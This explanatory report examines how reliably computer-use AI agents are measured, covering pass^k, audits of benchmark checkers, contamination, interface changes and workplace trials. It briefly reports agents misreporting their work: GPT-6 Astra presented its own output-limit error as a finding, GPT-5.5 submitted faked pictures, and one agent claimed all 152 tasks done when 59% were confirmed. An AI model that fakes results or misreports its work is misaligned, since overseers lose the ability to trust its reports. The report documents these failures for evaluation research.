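Two very different agents could both average 44%. One might complete the same 44% of tasks on every run, while the other might have a 44% chance on each task, so nobody could predict which ones it would finish. The first would be much more useful because its owner could find out which tasks it can do and give it only those.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure in 2024 that separates the two. They called it pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and there are N tasks, then

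pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

Here are three invented agents that all succeed half the time on average:

| Chance of success | One attempt | Both of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 50% | 41% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Researchers don't know pᵢ, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice is 15/28, or 54%.

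An average completion rate only sets limits on pass^k. Opus 5 has a binary completion rate of 44.3%, so its pass^4, the chance of completing a task on all four attempts, could be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

People often confuse pass^k with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is always at least as high as the average success rate, and it suits work where mistakes do no harm and success is easy to recognise. It is a poor measure for an agent that files expense claims, because getting one claim in four right is not good enough.

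### What repeated runs show

Few computer-use results can be used to calculate pass^k. Most entries on the OSWorld-Verified board are single runs. An exception is Agent S3 with GPT-5, which averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had been equally likely to succeed on each of the roughly 360 tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5 points. The smaller variation suggests that it tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks from run to run.

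This makes a rough estimate of pass² possible. If the tasks in a run don't affect one another, the variance of the score is σ² = (1/N²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Rearranging gives

pass² = average − Nσ²

which comes to about 54%. Agent S3 would therefore complete about 54% of the tasks twice in a row, compared with 39% if every task were equally uncertain and 63% if it were perfectly consistent. A standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

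The same agent reached 69.9% when it made ten attempts at each task and a further step picked the best one. This method can make an agent more dependable, but it costs roughly ten times as much to run. It would also be hard to use on a live expense system, where ten attempts could mean ten submitted claims.

OpenAI has published more recent figures, from a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four, so it must have failed many of the same tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it could do nearly all the tasks, but not every time.

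Astra's two figures imply a pass⁴ between 61% and 74%, again if the attempts were independent. It would be 61% if Astra had an 89% chance on every task except a few that it could never do, and 74% if it always solved 70% of the tasks and had a 59% chance on each of the rest. So an agent that fails 12% of the time would fail at least once in four attempts on 26–39% of the tasks. These tasks involve code, and the figures may be quite different for work in graphical programs.

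*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that consistency is only one part of reliability. Drawing on fields such as safety engineering, it adds robustness (how well an agent copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how serious its failures are). It warns that a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable, so researchers need to test reliability separately.

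OSWorld 2.0 provides some evidence on robustness, which it tests with messages that arrive midway through a task, and on safety, which it tests by checking for side effects. The runs in which agents stopped too soon suggest poor predictability. There is much less evidence on consistency, because most of the published scores come from one run and companies summarise repeated runs in different ways. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 is an average of five runs, while Google's for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. Anthropic's five runs would be enough to calculate pass⁵, but the published figure is only the average.

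Predictability may matter more to users than a slightly higher average success rate. If an agent completed 44% of its tasks and accurately flagged the other 56%, a person could take over the flagged ones and trust the rest. The June models rarely flagged the tasks they failed. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 108 tasks and ran out of steps on one. In most of the others, it stopped as if it had finished the work.

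## Audits of the benchmark scores

Almost every figure so far depends on a checker, usually a short program that tests the result to determine whether the agent succeeded. If checkers are often wrong, or if agents can pass without using the software as intended, the scores are weaker evidence of what agents can do, and even weaker evidence of what they can learn.

### Re-examining 150 failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined runs that checkers had marked as failures. In July 2026 they drew 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks, all with public records of the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They chose the runs at random but spread them across agents and, for OSWorld, across programs.

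GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each classed every run as a real failure, a success that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups disagreed, the final label was the majority choice among the two groups and the two models. For the other 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared label.

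They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases (10.7%) the checker was at fault, and in seven (4.7%) the task was broken:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Successes rejected | Broken tasks | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
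| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena task, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five that did, but the checker rejected the answer. A broken OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, but it ran on a virtual machine with no battery information.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The share of wrong verdicts also depends on the labeller, and ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% among the 104 runs that people reviewed. Still, OSWorld's errors are notable because they remained after the repairs of July 2025.

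The audited agents failed more often because they did not learn from what the screen showed them than because they operated it incorrectly. Of the 122 real failures, 36 came from an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page went on showing "No Results". Only nine failures came from clicking the wrong place or choosing the wrong control.

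### What the audit leaves out

Dong and colleagues didn't examine any runs marked as successes, so their audit can't show whether scores are too low overall. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If 10.7% of its 40 failures were really successes, its score should be about four points higher. But if four of its 60 passes were really failures, the errors would roughly cancel out. For an agent that scores 86, as Claude Fable 5 did on OSWorld-Verified, one or two mistaken passes would cancel the correction.

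The 15.3% figure may not apply to newer models either. As agents improve, real failures become rarer but broken tasks remain, so wrong verdicts probably make up a growing share of recorded failures.

Checkers sometimes pass work that should fail. In one OSWorld task, a user says the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet is at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower figure, even an unreadable 10%. An agent's own report can't replace a checker, though. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with a log of what the website had registered. One agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the log confirmed only 59%.

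Checker errors have a more predictable effect on a measured gain. Let r be the share of correct results that a checker rejects and a the share of wrong results that it accepts. An agent with a true success rate of p then gets a recorded score of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. Subtracting the score of a stateless run from the score with experience gives

recorded gain = (1 − r − a) × true gain

If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, a true gain of 20 points appears as 17. Random errors therefore make learning look smaller but don't create the appearance of it, provided the error rates are the same in both runs. The rates will differ if the agent learns which answers the checker tends to accept, whether or not they are correct, as probably happened with ContinualSkillBench's healthcare questions.

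### Doing the task without the program

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025 to find out what its 361 tasks require. One reviewer categorised every task and another checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a command line. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. For example, one task is to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent has to find out which file is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest. For almost half of the tasks, therefore, a pass is weak evidence that the agent can find its way around a graphical program.

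The reviewers also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires noon pick-up and return times, which the user never mentioned. About another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time. Many instructions were also ambiguous. The two reviewers couldn't agree whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it, so even an agent that knew the program perfectly could guess wrong.

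This describes the benchmark after XLANG Lab's July repairs, which mainly made the checkers more tolerant. For example, when a user asks for double spacing in two paragraphs, the checker now ignores the spacing of the empty line between them. The lab later changed about another 10% of the instructions. Some of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from repairs to the test.

OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites, and most of its tasks involve at least two programs or services. But agents often bypassed the visible interface.

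### When success may be recall

Contamination occurs when material from a test reaches the model before or during the test. The model's training data may include the program's manual, the task or the solution. OSWorld's tasks are public, and XLANG Lab keeps the reference solutions on Hugging Face, a public site for models and data. An agent with internet access could download the solutions during a run, although Epoch AI knew of no case where this had happened.

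Contamination makes recall look like mastery of new software. It also raises the score of the stateless run, which leaves less room for improvement from experience, so a contaminated test may hide learning that an uncontaminated one would show.

Hidden test sets, such as ARC-AGI-3's, keep the tasks out of training data as long as they don't leak. Agents can't recall invented rules from training until someone publishes them. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, therefore plan to release their benchmark in successive sets of 300 tasks. Of the first 300, 180 use the 18 programs they built for the benchmark. Emelyanov and colleagues instead disguised familiar services by removing brand names, giving pages neutral addresses and filling a bookshop with made-up authors and titles.

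The most informative check is to keep the task the same and change the interface. If the agent's score drops sharply, the agent was probably relying on the old interface.

### Changing a familiar interface

The smallest change to a benchmark is to rename the agent's actions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but kept the descriptions of what each action did. AgentLM-14B had been trained on recordings that used the original names. In a simulated shop, its score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which lacked that training, did slightly better with the new names. Renaming can also hurt general-purpose models. GPT-5 mini coped with synonyms, but its score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

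*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in the styles of six periods of web design. Qwen3 4B, a small model, completed 22.0% of the tasks on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth, which has a modern design. After training on the oldest version alone, its score rose to 23.0% on that version but fell to 9.7% on the fifth. People scored about 97% on every version.

A larger experiment used real phone apps. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, took the 11 apps of AndroidWorld, a popular benchmark, and added 41 others that do the same jobs. An agent might have to set the same alarm in several clock apps. Across 11 agents, success fell from 38.7% in the original apps to 27.3% in the others. The researchers also wrote new tasks for all the apps, which helps to separate knowledge of the tasks from knowledge of the apps:

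| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, other apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, other apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

Gemini scored about as well on new tasks as on old ones in the original apps, so it probably hadn't memorised the tasks. Its score fell only when the app changed. UI Voyager, a small model trained for phone control, scored less than half as well on new tasks as on the old ones in the same apps, which suggests it had learned the AndroidWorld tasks themselves.

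Giving the agents a list of sub-goals that applied to any app didn't close the gap. In five of the ten categories of app, the list raised success by 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 points in the other apps. In the remaining five categories, it lowered success overall. The agents seem to have needed knowledge of the particular app, which learning on the job would have to supply.

But the other apps may be harder to use. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task, but didn't measure how often people succeeded. They also don't know which apps were in the models' training data. Interface design can matter this much. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two smaller models the same tasks in old and new releases of six programs. The models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 comparisons. In QGIS, a mapping program, Claude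 Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. In one task, the agent had to build 11 ranges of values by hand in the old release, but could use a single operation in the new one. But the models used code instead of the screen, and they may also have been more familiar with the newer releases.

Shen and colleagues tested people as well as newer models, with 48 tasks on each platform:

| | Linux | Windows | Android | macOS | iOS |
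|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 54.2% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 39.6% | 18.8% |

People did about equally well on every system, so harder tasks don't explain the agents' low scores on Apple's. Touch screens don't explain them either, because Opus 5.5 and Astra beat people on Android. I suspect much of the gap comes from agents having had less practice on Apple's systems. Linux and Android are easy to copy and run in large numbers, while macOS and iOS tests need Apple hardware. Whatever the cause, frontier agents in November 2026 didn't learn the conventions of Apple's systems well enough within 300 steps to match people. The harness showed them only the current screen and the last three steps, which probably made learning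 harder. OSWorld runs on Linux, so a high score there may be a poor guide to how well an agent would do in an office that uses Macs.

Test computers are also tidier than real ones. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), every agent completed fewer tasks when researchers added disturbances to the interface.

### Comparing two OSWorld 2.0 figures

Steel.dev's notes show that the launch figures for Claude Fable 5.1 (a partial score of 77.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) come from different tests. Both companies started from the release of 8 August 2026, which has different tasks and grading from the June release. Anthropic then made its own changes and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the AI judge. OpenAI used the offline subset and reported its best score across reasoning-effort levels.

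Results for a single model, Claude Opus 5, show how much such choices can matter:

| Source of the Opus 5 figure | Conditions | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI's run, as listed by Steel.dev | Maximum effort, 500 steps | 68.3% |
| OpenAI's launch table | Offline subset | 70.2% |
| Anthropic | Average of five runs, 500 steps, Opus 4.8 as judge | 70.6% |
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Maximum effort | 77.7% |

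The highest figure, from Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, is 9.4 points above the lowest, a wider gap than the 5.3 points between Fable and Astra. Other settings also affect scores. Letting Opus 4.8 send several actions at once raised its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%, and a higher step limit improved Opus 4.7's score. The fairest comparison here is between Astra's 72.6% and Opus 5's 70.2%, because both come from the offline subset. Steel.dev lists no offline score for Fable 5.1.

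### Which way the errors point

An error that flatters an agent's score can hide its learning, so this guide treats the two separately:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Likely effect on a measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects correct results | Too low | Too small |
| Task is impossible | Too low | Too small |
| Harness discards what the agent has worked out | Too low | Too small |
| Step limit is too short | Too low | Either, since experience can save steps |
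| Checker accepts wrong results | Too high | Too small |
| Model saw the program, task or solution in training | Too high | Too small |
| Agent uses code where the test is meant to measure interface skill | Too high | Too small, if it never has to learn the program |
| Developer reports the best of several runs | Too high | Too large, if only the experienced agent gets several runs |
| Feedback teaches the agent what the checker accepts | Too high | Too large |

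## Observation of agents at work

Benchmark designers choose the tasks and decide in advance what counts as success. At work, an agent's users decide both, so workplace reports are better evidence of whether agents are useful. They are weaker evidence of learning, because the results can improve for other reasons. A company may switch to a stronger model, its staff may write better instructions, or they may stop giving agents the jobs that agents get wrong.

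### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures the effect on their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main estimates. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

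A report from 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how OpenAI judged success at that time. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI probably used a similar method for the November estimates.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could make a large difference to the success rate. Suppose only 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of those, or about 28 tasks. The true success rate could then be anywhere from about 28%, if every unclear task failed, to about 68%, if every one succeeded. OpenAI's September report doesn't give the share of tasks it excluded.

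It also matters whether a figure counts only unaided work. According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If those rates had been the same all year and researchers had delegated only these two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would have raised overall success from 30% to 47% without any agent improving. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began delegating more ambitious work, which would tend to lower the success rate.

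Some of the improvement surely comes from better agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between March and October, each much stronger than the one before. The median researcher's daily AI use also rose, from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices. Better agents and higher spending could together double the success rate even if no agent remembered anything between tasks.

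The evidence that agents are useful is stronger. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells the agents, and it also chose what to measure. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. But it published the 25% figure and the complaints, which it could have left out.

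### Are unfamiliar internal tools to blame?

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out the gap between agents' results on monitoring and on serving code. The gap may exist because the code for serving models is OpenAI's own, so an agent has to learn it on the job. If so, the 25% for serving code would show how badly agents learn unfamiliar software.

The other evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Monitoring a training run at OpenAI presumably involves internal tools too, and agents do it well. The September report adds that staff say agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the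 questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

This is some of the best workplace evidence that agents can cope with private software, although it is indirect. The tools may have become more reliable, or researchers may have got better at using them. OpenAI could also have trained its models on its own code and documentation, in which case the agents would be recalling how the tools work rather than learning it on the job.

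The difference in difficulty between the two jobs more likely explains most of the gap. An agent that monitors a run reads logs and reports anything unusual. Code that serves a model has to be correct and fast while handling many requests at once, and a small mistake can make the whole task fail. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, OpenAI could give agents the same kind of serving task in a well-known public codebase and in its own.

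### Figures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code. At Anthropic, according to the Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

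OpenAI, Google and Anthropic measure their agents' independence differently, so their figures can't be compared directly and are more useful for following each company over time. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks alone, but OpenAI counts only tasks within one range of difficulty that a researcher chose to delegate. Google's agents finished 12% of code changes alone, but the total includes many changes that nobody would have expected an agent to make alone. Anthropic weights its tasks by the time a person would spend on them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

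The sources do agree that people remained closely involved. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

### A new hire's tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research organisation that reviewed OSWorld's tasks, tested agents on its own work in February. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over parts of his job to them, and they failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the idea, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly and keep checking how well AI does them.

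The organisation repeated the experiment on a larger scale in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

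In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Results on OSWorld 2.0 showed a similar gap between partial scores and finished work.

Two of the failures bear on learning. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that picking up patterns from examples was a general weakness. This matters because much of what a new employee must learn about a workplace, such as what a good chart looks like there, isn't written down as rules.

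In the other case, Astra ran a pilot experiment on AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although it had the evidence of its own mistake. The report would have misled a colleague who relied on it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although the first two have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

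The tests may make progress look slower than it is. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and partly automated it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the remaining ones will always look too hard for them.

The agents in the October test also had only one attempt at each task, so the results can't confirm or refute Patel's complaint that models fail to improve with practice. An employee told that their first chart was too cluttered would probably make a better second one. To test whether agents would too, Epoch could return each piece of work with comments, assign a similar task a week later, and compare the result with that of an agent that has no memory of the first task.

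### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. It has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, together worth about $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, video animation, audio production and web applications. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at 11.5 hours of work and $200. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's version at least as good.

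When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best agents available in December would probably score higher.

News reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% rather than 15.8%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The two scores match 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so the Center probably judged the remaining projects later.

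Some of the rise since October 2025 comes from the new harness rather than the models. In this harness, a second agent plays a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the client's brief and returns the work for changes until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable's tokens cost more.

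The Center also tried AI judges, which would have been much cheaper than people, but they overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Judging the work therefore requires operating specialist software, which agents do badly. The task is easier for OpenAI's AI classifier when it can check whether code runs, but this result is also a reason to be cautious about the 46%.

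According to 新智元, the usual pattern that jobs which take people longer are harder for AI does not hold on this index. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the models of June 2026 completed none of the longest tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that freelance work depends more on particular programs and on visual judgement. An agent that can't use animation software well will fail both an animation job that takes a person two hours and one that takes twenty.

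The automation rate of 15.8% is strong evidence that agents could rarely replace freelancers in mid-2026. It is of very little use for judging whether agents retain what they learn, because each project counts separately and no client comes back with a second job.

### Computer tasks that users set themselves

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let members of the public test computer-use agents on tasks of their choice. Each user chose Windows or Ubuntu Linux and set up the desktop, using one of more than 600 prepared starting points or their own files and websites. The user then wrote a task, such as uploading a CV to a Slack channel, and two agents attempted it at the same time on identical computers. The user watched both without knowing which agents they were, said whether each had succeeded, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

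The researchers turn these votes into a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. If agents A and B have scores E_A and E_B, the chance that a user prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 1167, and UI-TARS-1.5 had 1092, so users would prefer Sonnet 4 about 61% of the time.

After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents, all from 2025 or earlier. This table compares the five agents that had also taken other tests. The ranks are among these five, or among four where a benchmark has no result for Sonnet 4:

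| Agent | Judged correct in the arena | Arena rank | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues call the reversals striking. That seems fair for the two web benchmarks, where Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 both beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lost to it in the arena. It is harder to justify for OSWorld, where only two neighbouring agents change places. (A chart in the paper puts UI-TARS-1.5 fourth in the arena, but the leaderboard has it third.)

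The researchers split 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, then ranked the agents on each set. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others. This fits the results from SoftwareGym, where specialised models did much worse in new programs than in OSWorld's, and suggests that some agents had learned to do the benchmark's kind of task more than to use computers in general.

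Users mostly preferred the agent that got the task right, but they also liked agents that recovered from their errors and asked for help at sensible moments, even when both agents completed about the same amount. This preference is encouraging because recovering from an error involves a little learning within the task, though users might also favor an agent that only looks careful.

The arena's tasks are more varied than a benchmark's but not quite like real work. Of the 1,058 participants, 821 were paid recruits who had to think of a task and may not have needed the result. Three people independently labelled recordings of the same 100 runs and sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. Their agreement on correctness was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

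### Teaching agents how an organisation works

An agent that starts work at a company lacks the unwritten knowledge that employees have, such as who approves an unusual expense. In February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, its platform for running agents in companies. It argued that many agent applications fail because "they don't have the context they need", and that the models' intelligence wasn't what was holding companies back. Frontier is meant to supply that context by connecting a company's databases, ticketing systems and internal applications. OpenAI compares the process to onboarding an employee, with feedback from managers and memories that the agent builds as it works.

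This is a vendor describing a problem that its product solves, but the diagnosis fits the experiments in which handwritten skill files raised agents' scores. There is less evidence for the claim that agents improve with experience. In OpenAI's main example, engineers at one company spent almost half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents that could search the simulation logs, internal documents and code cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents got faster over the months or were that fast on the first day, in which case the improvement came from access to the records.

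OpenAI also sends its own engineers to work alongside a customer's staff. Some of what looks like an agent learning a company's workflow may therefore be an engineer learning it and writing it down. The customer benefits either way, but if the agent couldn't keep up by itself, the customer would have to pay for that work again when the workflow next changed.

The media and software company Every (2026) describes another way to keep what people teach an agent. It is building a personal benchmark for each employee from the corrections they already give AI, such as where to put a comma or how many ideas belong on a slide. The company can then test any model against those standards, so it keeps the lessons and can use them to choose a new model as well as to correct the old one. Its head of evaluations ran his own benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could do much of his daily work.

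Enthusiastic accounts from individual users are harder to interpret. The testers at Latent Space found that GPT-6 Astra could monitor its own training runs, stop the bad ones and manage 20 to 50 other agents at once, much as a junior engineer might. They say they wrote about Astra rather than its competitors because OpenAI gave them the most generous trial limits. They chose the projects themselves and became more ambitious over the month as they learned what worked, so at least some of the learning was theirs, not Astra's.

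A company could test fairly cheaply whether its agents learn from correction. It would record each mistake that an employee corrects, wait for a later task in which the same mistake is possible, and give that task both to the agent with its notes and to the same model without them. If the mistake disappears only with notes that the agent wrote itself, the agent has learned, but if it disappears only after an employee rewrites the instructions, the improvement came from the employee. If it disappears both with and without the notes, it was probably a chance error, or the later task was easier. Cursor's trial of its retrained coding model came closest to this test, but it tested new weights rather than what one agent remembered about one office.
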